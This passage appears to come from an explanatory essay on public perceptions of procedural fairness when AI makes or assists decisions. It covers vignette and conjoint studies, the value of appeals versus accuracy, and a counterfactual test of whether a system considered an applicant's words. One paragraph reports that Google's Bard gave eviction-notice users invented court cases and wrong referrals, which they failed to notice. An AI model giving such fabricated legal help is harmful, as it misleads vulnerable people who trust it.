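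Scores depended more on the type of case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. The study's published estimates imply a score of about 3.6 for a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund and about 4.4 for an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may think public courts are fairer than private arbitration. Lee's results also suggest that people would mind an algorithm less when it checks a lens for a smudge than when it judges a man's guilt. The gap between human and algorithm was smallest for the refund and largest for the sentence, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

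### What a fairness rating measures

To find out why people preferred the human judge, Chen and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how often the decision-maker was right and to rate whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by an intermediate belief. If perceived accuracy explained the whole gap, people who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would rate them equally fair.

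| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the fairness gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| How often it is right | 29.3% |
| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John felt he could voice his arguments | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that "hard" factors such as accuracy and thoroughness explain the gap better than "soft" ones such as voice. The stories described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, but participants evidently believed this less about the algorithm.

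The tiny figure for voice is less informative than it looks. For both kinds of judge, each story stated outright whether John could speak, which left people little room to think that the algorithm gave him less opportunity. The question also covered only the opportunity to speak. Voice also includes being considered, and the questions about relevant facts and John's perspective, which come closer to that, accounted for far more of the gap. On this reading, people accepted that John could speak but doubted that the algorithm would take in what he said.

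Mediation analysis also rests on a strong assumption, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They randomised who decided but not what participants believed about accuracy. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge may give it low marks on every question, and the analysis would treat the low mark for accuracy as a cause of the low mark for fairness. The researchers adjusted for people's trust in legal authorities, which removes one such source of error but not others.

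Even so, ratings of "procedural fairness" don't measure process alone. Suppose a benefit office replaces its algorithm with a more accurate one and publishes the new error rate, but keeps the same letters and right of appeal. If the estimates above are even roughly right, fairness ratings will rise, and anyone who reads them as a measure of treatment will wrongly report that treatment has improved. The ratings could also fall after a newspaper story about mistakes, even if the office had started to give proper reasons that month.

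People's view of the result also affects how they rate the process. Binns and colleagues noticed that participants tended to treat statements about justice as another way of asking whether they agreed with the decision. The researchers therefore first asked a separate question about agreement, so that people could express that opinion before rating the process. Evaluators could likewise ask about accuracy first, or randomly vary the stated error rate, as Wang and colleagues did in their hiring experiment.

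Lindermayr and colleagues propose a more general explanation. They hypothesise that people judge a system's fairness mainly by their mental model of it, meaning what information they think it uses and how they think it reaches a decision. People without the time or motivation to study a system base this model on superficial cues, so it may be wrong. The hypothesis is untested, but it is consistent with participants rating an algorithm lower even after reading that it was highly accurate.

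Such beliefs can also go out of date. Chen and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when few people had talked to a computer that could follow an argument. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. The precedent supplied pointed towards upholding the conviction in some versions and reversing it in others. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathy, whereas the judges, on average, discounted the precedent and favoured the sympathetic defendant.

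Posner and Saran leave open whether that makes GPT-4o the more accurate judge. The answer depends on what one thinks judges are for. But if the public came to believe GPT-4o was more accurate, the fairness gap would probably shrink without any change in how machines treat people.

### When AI only assists

The largest British experiments on the subject tested AI in a supporting role, with a human judge still in charge. *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) asked people about the tribunal chamber that hears appeals over welfare benefits. Sargeant reports that the study included two randomised experiments, with samples chosen to represent the UK population. Each compared a description of the ordinary process with one in which AI took over one supporting task. In one experiment, with 1,186 people, AI summarised the bundle (the file of papers for the case). In the other,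 with 1,242, it recorded and summarised the hearing.

| What the AI did | Statement | Ordinary process | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised the case papers | The judge could make an informed decision (strongly agree) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Summarised the case papers | The process ensured fairness (agree) | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Summarised the hearing | The judge could make an informed decision (agree) | 30.4% | 19.0% |
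| Summarised the hearing | The process ensured fairness (agree) | 23.3% | 14.5% |

Ratings fell by a statistically significant amount on every dimension the researchers measured, including dignity and transparency. Many respondents, in their own words, described the tools as shortcuts unworthy of a judge, or as a threat to voice and careful consideration. Some suspected that the government could use the tools to manipulate cases.

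AI summaries of the papers cut agreement about fairness by 36 percentage points, and AI summaries of the hearing cut it by 9. These drops are hard to compare because agreement differed so much even for the ordinary process, at 57.9% in the papers experiment and 23.3% in the hearing experiment. The two descriptions may have given different impressions of the tribunal, or the figures may count agreement differently. Agreement still fell proportionally more for the papers (by nearly two thirds) than for the hearing (by nearly two fifths).

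That order makes sense if people mainly worry about whether anyone considered the case. Suppose the first applicant at the benefit office appeals and sends in her account papers with a letter from her sister. If the judge reads an AI summary of the file, perhaps nobody reads the letter. A judge who gets an AI summary of the hearing has still heard her speak. A person makes the decision in both cases, so respondents can't have been objecting to a machine judge. Their answers look more like the doubts about thoroughness that Chen and colleagues found.

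A survey in Kenya produced a very different result. Flanagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, gave each of 2,246 people in a nationally representative sample a story about a judge who relied on legal analysis from either a human law clerk or an AI one. Ratings of the decisions' legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two versions, and the average rating with an AI clerk was above the midpoint of the scale.

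Sargeant suggests that national institutions, existing levels of trust or the framing of the British stories might explain the contrast. The difference in comparison groups could also matter a great deal. Everyone in the Kenyan survey read about a judge who delegated some of the work, and only the delegate varied. The British researchers compared AI help with the ordinary process, so they introduced a summary and an AI at the same time. Some respondents might have objected just as strongly to a summary by a junior clerk. With a third group that read about a human summary, the researchers could have measured how much of the fall was due to AI.

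In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States about judges who used no AI, used it as a supplement, or relied on it entirely. They report that people liked judging without AI best. Ratings dropped most sharply when the judge relied on AI alone, particularly for legitimacy and procedural justice.

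Averages hid some differences between groups. Black participants gave somewhat higher ratings for legitimacy and procedural justice overall than White and Hispanic participants did. People who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants. Fine and colleagues suggest that some people may see AI as a corrective to human bias. This is plausible, but the higher overall ratings don't establish it, since they could reflect a different view of courts in general.

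People seem to compare a machine with the human process they think they would otherwise get, so a low opinion of that process makes the machine look better. In a German experiment, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) told some participants about inequality in criminal sentencing and then asked about algorithms in court. The information made AI more acceptable among 298 members of the public, but not among 267 judges, who already knew about the disparities and were much more sceptical of AI throughout.

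Keeping a human involved doesn't reliably restore ratings. In a study of note-taking in social care, Meers and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted AI notes about as much as handwritten ones if a human checked them, and ranked unchecked AI notes lower on every aspect of procedural fairness. But Yurrita and colleagues found no effect of human oversight on loan decisions, and the British tribunal ratings fell even with a judge in charge. What the human does may matter more than whether one is involved. Checking an AI's notes adds care to the process, whereas respondents may have thought that a judge who reads an AI's summary was taking less care.

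### What vignettes leave out

Participants in a vignette study are observers, and observers in Thibaut and Walker's experiments overlooked things that mattered to the people in the case. Participants in the John Smith studies were even further removed, because they had to guess what a fictional man felt to answer the question about voice.

Around a fifth of the participants in Chen and colleagues' studies answered incorrectly when asked whether John had had a hearing. Those people can't have responded to the hearing as intended, so the effect of noticing a hearing is probably larger than 0.3 points.

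Vignettes usually leave out the delay and expense of a human decision. John gets his hearing before a judge immediately and for free, so ratings of his case don't show whether a real applicant would put up with a long wait to see a human. The ratings also don't show whether people would accept a decision, appeal against it or comply with it.

The most serious omission is the machine's own behaviour. In most of these experiments the algorithm doesn't communicate with anyone, so it can't come across as patient, muddled or rude. Participants react to the word "algorithm" or "AI" and to whatever they associate with it. Vignettes are therefore a good way to learn how the public would respond to news that a tribunal was about to adopt AI, but a poor guide to how people will feel after dealing with a particular system.

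Margaret Hagan (2024) asked 15 American adults to use Google's Bard chatbot to respond to a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6 after they had used it. Its answers included invented court cases and referrals to organisations in the wrong place, and the participants did not notice. With so few people, the numbers mean little for the wider public, but using Bard clearly raised the participants' trust in it, and the quality of its help didn't justify the increase.

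### Real conversations with AI

Researchers can separate the effect of a machine's behaviour from the effect of its label by showing people real AI output and varying what they say about its source. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and got a reply written by either an AI model or another person. The researchers also varied whether the reply was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, so some labels were false.

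Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. A vignette study would have detected only the second effect, making AI seem simply worse at making people feel heard.

Schneiders and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for legal advice in three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. The difference disappeared when participants knew the source. Without being told the source, they could tell the two apart only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

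Labeling a response as AI-generated makes it harder to measure how well a system treats people, because the ratings then also reflect attitudes to AI, which may change from year to year. Ratings collected without the label reflect only the words, but they are less realistic, since people will often know, and arguably should be told, that they are dealing with a machine. An evaluator who collects both can at least see how large the label's effect is.

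People can also find a chatbot polite without feeling that it understood them. In 2018, researchers tested a chatbot for the Children's Legal Centre in Wales with 14 people. It sorted messages by legal issue almost perfectly, but while users gave it an average of 7.6 out of 10 for politeness, they gave it only 5.0 for understanding them. Current models would probably do better, but asking users only how pleasant this chatbot was would not have revealed its weakness.

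None of these conversations led to a decision about the person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) came closer to studying such a decision in *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Given the choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and those who spoke to the AI were about half as likely to report gender discrimination. The AI interviews also led to 12% more job offers.

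About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine. Lee's vignette study gave reason to expect more resentment, since its participants thought an algorithm less fair than a person at making hiring decisions. The other applicants may have felt that the interview gave them a fair chance to speak, or they may simply have found it convenient. Recruiters reviewed every interview and chose whom to hire, so applicants were judging a machine that conducted the interview but did not make the decision.

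## Whether process has weight of its own beside accuracy

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, discuss an argument that a separate measure of procedural justice is superfluous. If a procedure is just only to the extent that it leads to the right outcomes, then someone who knows the outcomes already knows everything that matters about the procedure. An employer, for example, could judge its hiring system solely by how often it picks the right people. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp draw the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory, as they read it, ties procedural justice closely to outcomes.

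Rawls's account is controversial, so they don't adopt this reduction and, for now, keep process and outcome separate. But they think a concept should be split only where there is a real difference in the world. Nobody would gain, for example, by dividing justice into "a-justice", for procedures whose names begin with the letters A to M, and "b-justice" for the rest. By this test, procedural justice needs its own measure only if procedures matter in some way that outcomes don't capture.

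Their example is an employer that fills jobs by lottery. Everyone has the same chance, yet the lottery feels unfair because it ignores merit. They then suggest that one might measure procedural fairness by whether the people hired do well in the job, which is a measure of accuracy. So the example shows that equal chances aren't enough for fairness, but not that process matters apart from accuracy. A better test would compare two procedures that reach the same right answers but treat people differently, like the hearing and the one-word notice at the benefit office.

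Even someone who thinks process matters only for accuracy may have to look at the procedure. An employer can see how its recruits perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed, and a benefit office may never learn which of its refusals were wrong. Where it is hard to check whether decisions were right, a working appeals process is some evidence about their accuracy.

On the relational account, process can't be reduced to accuracy, because a hearing that expresses a person's standing can be worth having even when it changes nothing, as the 1990 experiment on late voice suggests. If so, the value applicants place on an appeal should depend little on how often the system errs, whereas if they only want mistakes reversed, it should rise with the error rate. An experiment can test these predictions about what people value, but it can't settle whether they are right to value an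 appeal, or whether an employer owes them one regardless.

### Measuring weights through choices

Most people will agree that explanations and appeals are important, since they give up nothing by agreeing. A choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, requires them to make trade-offs. The researcher describes two options using the same list of features, randomly sets the value of each feature, and asks people to pick one option. Marketing researchers have used the method since the early 1970s. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed how to estimate causal effects from these choices without assuming anything about how people make them.

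They proposed a quantity called the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For an appeal, it is the average change in the probability that someone picks a hiring system when the system gains an appeal and its other features stay the same. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, give a general definition, which in this case amounts to:

AMCE of an appeal = Σ π(b) × [P(1, b) − P(0, b)]

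Here b is one combination of the system's other features, and π(b) is how often that combination occurs in the experiment. When a system with those features is compared with a random rival, P(1, b) is the probability that a random respondent picks the system if it has an appeal, and P(0, b) is the probability if it doesn't. The sum runs over every possible b.

Nobody could compare all these pairs of systems directly. Random assignment makes that unnecessary, because systems with and without an appeal have the same mix of other features on average. The sum therefore equals a difference between two simple shares:

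AMCE of an appeal = (share of systems with an appeal that people picked) − (share of systems without one that people picked)

In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers picked 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that didn't, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of offering an appeal is 15.6 percentage points. A linear regression estimates the effects of all the features at once. The method assumes that choices don't depend on earlier pairs or on which side of the screen each system appears. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for pair order and screen side, no effect changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

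### What job seekers chose

Each of the 1,919 job seekers made eight choices between systems that differed in up to six features. One was the rate of wrongful rejections, and another was who decided: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI had let through, or a human with suggestions from the AI. The other four were a meaningful explanation, an opt-out (the right to ask for a human evaluation from the start), an appeal to a human after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

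| Change to the system | Effect on the chance that a job seeker picks it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Putting a human in charge of the decision affected choices about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. The audit had the smallest effect, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. An audit may reveal that a system treats some groups worse, but it gives a rejected applicant no recourse.

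These averages don't refute the reduction argument, because even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten. Applicants could have wanted an appeal purely as protection against that error. A more telling test is whether they valued an appeal more as errors became more common.

### Testing for the absence of a change

An ordinary significance test can't establish that the value of an appeal stays the same, because a study with too few participants can miss a real change. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a change of at least a given size, then checks whether the data rule it out. Wang and colleagues used the 5-point threshold they had set in advance and tested separately for a rise and a fall of at least that size. Passing both tests, each at the 5% level, is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the change that lies entirely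 between −5 and +5.

| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (points) | 90% confidence interval | Within the 5-point bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Human decides (both versions) | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The results don't fit a simple error-correction account well. If an appeal is valuable only for the mistakes it reverses, and it reverses the same share of them at every error rate, it should be worth three times as much at 30% errors as at 10%. Given the average effect of 15.6 points, that implies roughly 8 points at 10% errors and 23 at 30%. The measured effect at 10% errors was 15 points, and the confidence interval for the increase between the two error rates has an upper bound of 2.2 points.

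The opt-out and the audit are weaker tests of the account. Nobody told the job seekers how accurate the human alternative was, and an audit concerns how errors are distributed across groups more than how many there are. The 5-point bound is also generous for the audit. The audit's effect is only 6.8 points, so a change that counted as negligible could have removed most of it.

Human involvement fell outside the bound, but its effect was smallest when errors were most common, the opposite of what we would expect if it mattered for correcting errors. The effect was 28.5 points at 10% errors, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. Even this decline is doubtful, because it is not statistically significant in a logit model, which accounts for how the same improvement moves a very low probability by fewer points than a moderate one.

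Over the tested range, the choices fit an additive score reasonably well. Such a score might give a system 27 points for a human decision-maker, 16 for an appeal, 13 each for an opt-out and an explanation, and 7 for an audit, then subtract 1.4 for each percentage point of wrongful rejections. Better accuracy can outweigh a missing appeal in this score, but an appeal still adds 16 points however accurate the system is. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues below a 10% wrongful rejection rate, and an appeal might well be worth much less if the system never made a mistake. Whether to add up rewards in the same way when training an AI system is a separate question.

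The result also doesn't show that applicants value an appeal as a mark of respect. They may have doubted that a sloppy company would handle appeals well, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Wang and colleagues add that concern for standing, concern for dignity, and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the pattern they found. An experiment that also varied how often appeals succeed would help. If applicants value appeals for correcting errors, an appeal that overturns half of all mistakes should be worth far more to them than one that overturns a twentieth, and its value should rise faster as errors increase.

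### Why the effects are not prices

Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points raised a system's chances by 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each point cut. Offering an appeal raised them by 15.6 points, so at that exchange rate it would seem to be worth about an 11-point cut in wrongful rejections. An employer might conclude that it could drop the appeal if it improved its system by that much.

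The conversion extrapolates linearly beyond the range in which anyone tested it. It implies that a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants would need an impossible error rate of minus 1% to make up for the loss of the appeal.

Wang and colleagues warn that differences between the effects are not marginal rates of substitution, meaning the amount of one thing that a person would give up to get more of another. An AMCE mixes how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it. Suppose 60 applicants in 100 slightly prefer an algorithm, but act on that only when two systems are otherwise alike, while the other 40 always pick the human. The average effect will favour the human although most applicants don't. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an AMCE can point the opposite way from the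 majority's preference even when every respondent is rational. That probably didn't happen with human involvement here, since 77% of the job seekers picked systems with a human more often than systems without one, though this count is noisy because each person made only eight choices. The exchange rate is still calculated from average effects, so there may be no applicant who would trade an appeal for 11 points of accuracy.

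The figures also depend on the mix of features in the experiment, because an AMCE averages over a mix that the researcher chooses, as Hainmueller and colleagues note. Two thirds of the systems in the hiring experiment left the decision to a human, and all three error rates were about equally common. Real employers may offer a very different mix. An appeal was worth about the same at each error rate, which is some reassurance, but only for the features that Wang and colleagues included.

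People also choose inconsistently. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent political science studies and found that respondents who saw the same pair twice, moments apart, picked the same option only about 75% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time. If slips are random and equally common for every pair, 75% agreement implies that measured effects are only about 70% of their true size. The ratio between an appeal and accuracy would stay the same, because both effects shrink by the same proportion. The equivalence result for appeals would also hold, because the interval of −2.0 to 2.2 would still be well within 5 points after scaling up. If people slip more often on some features than on others, the ratio could be wrong.

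The job seekers also didn't have to give anything up to get a feature. A real appeal takes time and effort and may fail, and someone who needs a job this month might prefer a quick answer from a more accurate system. They couldn't turn down both systems either. Their choices were hypothetical, but real applications would not necessarily be a better guide. In the same survey, average intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring was 3.24 out of 5, higher than the average belief that such employers have the right to decide this way, at 2.85. An employer could therefore receive many applications from people who doubt that its process is legitimate.

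### Earlier evidence on giving up process for accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) examined explanation as a process value, meaning whether people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. In one of its seven studies, 261 Americans rated how important this was for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate in decisions such as who gets a vaccine or a job. The average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and only slightly lower for the more accurate systems. This resembles the later finding that an explanation kept its value as hiring errors rose.

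In two further studies, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between a system that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but never accurate. On average, they modestly favoured accuracy. They favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions under which other participants had rated explanations most important.

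These findings are compatible because people can value an explanation and still give it up for a large enough gain in accuracy, and the slider offered the largest possible gain. In the hiring experiment, too, a 20-point cut in errors affected choices more than twice as much as an explanation did. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", which may have made accuracy sound more important.

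The value people place on explanations also depends on the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who spent five days on the question. The juries favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in other settings they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. One of their reasons was that explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects. This practical benefit doesn't depend on correcting the decision. A rejected applicant who learns which qualification was missing can use that information even if the rejection was right, so an explanation could keep its value at every error rate without expressing anything about the applicant's standing.

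In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran a choice experiment with about 9,000 Americans on who should decide about bank loans or about releasing defendants before trial. They randomly varied how many released defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted, and how often the decision-maker wrongly detained or refused white and minority people. When a human and an algorithm had the same average performance, respondents picked the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release and 4.3 for loans. In the release scenario, an algorithm could offset this preference with a crime rate 8 points lower.

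These gaps are much smaller than the effect of human involvement on job seekers. One possible reason is that the job seekers were choosing who would judge them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents were choosing on behalf of society. But the experiments also differ in the decisions at stake, the performance figures shown, and whether the human had help from an AI. Bansak and Paulson didn't test hearings, appeals or other elements of due process, so their results are more about who decides than how people are treated.

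They also found that what people say they care about can differ from what they choose. Asked directly about pretrial release, 26% named equal error rates across racial groups as their top priority, and 20% named a low rate of wrongful detention. But in respondents' choices, closing a 20-point gap between the groups counted for only about as much as cutting both groups' wrongful detention rates by 3 points. Respondents may have given the answer they thought was expected, or they may support equality more in principle than when it means giving something up. Importance ratings for process values probably have the same weakness.

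Beliefs about accuracy may account for part of the preference for humans. In the release scenario, people who thought humans were both fairer and more effective in real life picked the human 63% of the time, while those who thought this of algorithms picked the algorithm 56% of the time. Both groups saw performance figures that favoured neither side on average. Job seekers may likewise have assumed that a human would judge them better than the stated error rate implied. If so, some of the 27 points for human involvement reflect expected accuracy.

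## Turning voice and dignity into checkable criteria

The job seekers in the hiring experiment could compare systems on appeals because an employer either offers an appeal or doesn't. It is harder to check whether an employer listened to people or treated them with dignity. Two people who both care about dignity may disagree about whether the same rejection letter shows any. Anyone scoring a system on these values first has to break them down into criteria, meaning statements that someone can check against a particular case.

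### Procedure, conduct and experience

Some criteria concern facts about the procedure, such as whether the applicant had a chance to speak before the office decided. Others concern conduct, such as the tone of a letter, the reasons in it and whether it acknowledges what the applicant wrote. Criteria can also concern the applicant's experience, such as whether she felt that anyone listened.

Procedural facts are the easiest to check. Two timestamps can show whether a person's comments arrived before the decision. But an office can collect comments without considering them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that courts struggled to follow the expert questions behind agencies' decisions, so American law came to use records and stated reasons as proxies for the quality of those decisions. It cites a recent revision of an air pollution standard, in which the agency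 took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number. An auditor could confirm that every commenter had a chance to speak and still not know whether any comment made a difference.

An evaluator can judge conduct from a letter or transcript, but can't tell from the text alone whether its claims are true. "We have carefully considered your comments" looks the same whether or not anyone read them.

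Only the applicant can report her experience, but she can't see what happened to her comments after she sent them. Measures of experience and conduct can also give different results, as in the American policing trial, where officers became more respectful but residents' ratings of procedural justice did not detectably change. *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015) similarly distinguishes workplace justice rules, such as politeness, candour and timeliness, from the fairness judgements that people form by applying them. An employee can agree that her manager explained a decision and still think the decision was unfair.

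Sham voice can pass all of these checks. To catch it, an evaluator has to find out whether what the applicant said had any effect.

### Leventhal's six rules

Gerald Leventhal's six rules for fair procedure, published in 1980, are an early attempt at such criteria. Tyler lists them as consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality. A benefit office could use its logs to check parts of most of these rules, if the logs include the results of rerunning its software on copies of old files.

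| Rule | What logs can show | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across people and over time | Whether the same file gets the same decision twice | Which cases are alike |
| Suppression of bias | Whether the decision changes when only the applicant's name or sex does | Whether a difference between groups is justified |
| Accuracy of the information | Whether each figure matches a document in the file | Whether the office had enough information |
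| Correctability | How many people appeal, how long it takes and how many succeed | Whether the reviewer took a fresh look |
| Representation of those affected | Who had a chance to comment | Whether the procedure reflects their concerns |
| Ethicality | Very little, apart from known breaches such as secret recording | Almost everything |

A procedure can satisfy one requirement while breaking another. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) describes a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. A program can apply this rule identically to everyone, yet it may disadvantage women who took maternity leave. An auditor would find no inconsistency in the log, and would have to compare refusal rates for men and women to notice the problem.

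Leventhal also counted accuracy as part of fair process, so a total score across his six rules combines how the office treated people with whether it got the facts right. An evaluator interested in treatment should report accuracy separately. His representation rule is broader than one applicant's chance to speak, because it covers all the groups a procedure affects.

### The parts of voice

For one applicant and one decision, voice has at least five parts:

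- Invitation is whether the office asked for her side, through a channel she could use.
- Timing is whether it asked while the decision was still open.
- Comprehension is whether she understood what she was answering, and whether the office understood her answer.
- Consideration is whether what she said had a bearing on how the office reached its decision.
- Response is whether the office told her what it made of her argument.

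Checking whether an applicant was heard before a decision requires more than the date an official signed it. An AI tool may have recommended a refusal before she wrote anything, and the official may have signed it a week later. The log needs to record when the system first made a recommendation, and whether it made a new one after her comments arrived.

The person and the system can each fail to understand the other. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, imagine someone who asks how a system applies benefit rules to her situation and is told that a neural network breaks its inputs into tokens. That may be true, but it gives her nothing to respond to. To check whether the system has understood her, the office could have it restate her main point and ask her, before anyone decides her case, whether the restatement is correct.

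A single score for "engaging with the applicant" would conflate considering an argument with responding to it. An official may weigh an argument for an hour and then send a one-word notice, while a language model can write a fluent answer to any argument after the decision is fixed.

Metikoš and van Domselaar adopt a definition of voice as the willingness of authorities to listen attentively, "even when there is no chance of influencing the outcome". This definition fits the result of the 1990 experiment on late voice. An observer can look for signs that an official is listening attentively, such as asking follow-up questions or taking notes. With software, the closest check is whether the content of a person's statement changes anything the system produces.

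### A counterfactual test for consideration

The basic idea is to change a material statement in the submission and see whether the decision or the reasons respond. Suppose the savings limit is 10,000 and the applicant has 12,400 in an account in her own name. She writes that 3,000 of it belongs to her sister, though they never put this in writing. Under the (invented) rules, money in her account counts as hers unless a signed agreement shows that it belongs to someone else, so the office is right to refuse. A tester could then proceed as follows:

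1. Copy the file and change the statement so that the correct decision changes too. In this copy, she writes that she and her sister signed an agreement, and she encloses it. Her savings now count as 9,400, which is below the limit.
2. Make a second copy in which the original statement has different wording but the same meaning.
3. Run the system many times on each copy, because a language model may answer the same file differently from one run to the next.
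4. Compare the decisions and the reasons.

For the decision, the result is a difference between two shares:

effect of the statement = (share of runs that grant the benefit with the changed statement) − (share that grant it with the reworded statement)

If the system grants the benefit in 18 of 20 runs with the agreement and in 1 of 20 with the reworded original, the effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Without the reworded original, the tester couldn't tell whether the system was responding to the agreement itself or would respond to any change in the text.

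Computer scientists already use related methods to explain opaque models. LIME, one method that Metikoš and van Domselaar describe, makes small changes to the input, records the output and fits a simple model to the results. Such explanations may be accurate for one case and wrong for others, and several contradictory explanations can fit the same system. The test for consideration avoids some of these problems because it checks only whether a particular statement makes a difference in a particular file, not how the system decides.

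How to interpret a null result depends on whether the change should have altered the decision. If it should have, the system may have ignored the statement, or it may have considered it and misapplied the rule. The reasons in the letter can help show which happened. A letter that discusses the agreement but wrongly dismisses it suggests that the system misapplied the rule, while one that doesn't mention the agreement suggests that it ignored her statement.

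If the correct decision is the same for both statements, the tester can't learn from an unchanged decision whether the system considered what the applicant wrote. An applicant with 50,000 in the bank would be over the limit whatever she wrote about her sister's 3,000. The tester can still compare the system's reasons. Suppose the changed statement is that she is saving the 3,000 for her daughter's college fees. She loses either way, but the argument about her sister fails because of who owns the money, and the argument about college fees fails because the money's purpose is irrelevant. If the system gives the same reasoning for both, it probably didn't consider either.

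A null result is desirable for some facts, as when GPT-4o ignored legally irrelevant details about the defendant in the simulated war crimes appeal. A tester therefore has to know the rules well enough to decide in advance which statements should matter.

A null result can also occur because the changed fact still appears elsewhere in the file, or because the sample is too small to detect a real effect. If a tester changes a decisive statement in 20 randomly chosen files and no decision changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 files and no changed decisions, the limit falls to about 5%.

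A positive result shows that the statement made a difference, but not that the system understood it. The system might just react to the word "agreement". The tester could check by adding a copy in which the applicant writes that she and her sister never signed an agreement, which should not help her case. Changes in the stated reasons alone are weaker evidence than changes in the decision, because a model can repeat an applicant's words in a letter while basing the decision on the bank balance.

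Software is easier to hold to account than people in this respect, because an office can run its system on any number of altered copies of a case, while an official who sees the same case twice will notice.

### Does dignity add anything?

Dignity is harder to break into criteria, since philosophers disagree about whether the word has any content of its own. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an article in the *British Medical Journal* called "Dignity is a useless concept". According to a summary in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she argues that people at worst use the word as a slogan in place of an argument, and otherwise use it to mean something more precise, such as respect for persons, confidentiality or a ban on abuse. For example, she takes "dying with dignity" to mean that patients should make their own decisions about life-sustaining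 treatment. She concludes that medical ethics could drop the concept "without any loss of content".

One reply is that the proposed substitutes leave something out. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if dignity meant only autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate it. The article adds that Macklin's strategy could get rid of the concept of rights just as easily. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, accepts that people use "dignity" vaguely and as a slogan, but finds that they use "respect" and "autonomy" the same way. Its other main finding is that dignity covers more than those terms, including how people relate to one another and protect the vulnerable.

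Other philosophers have tried to give dignity a definite meaning. Barclay (2017) argues in *Dignitarian medical ethics* that people have dignity when others treat them as having equal status, which sick and frail patients often don't get. It isn't always clear what this requires in practice, but unlike a list of good manners, it involves comparing people.

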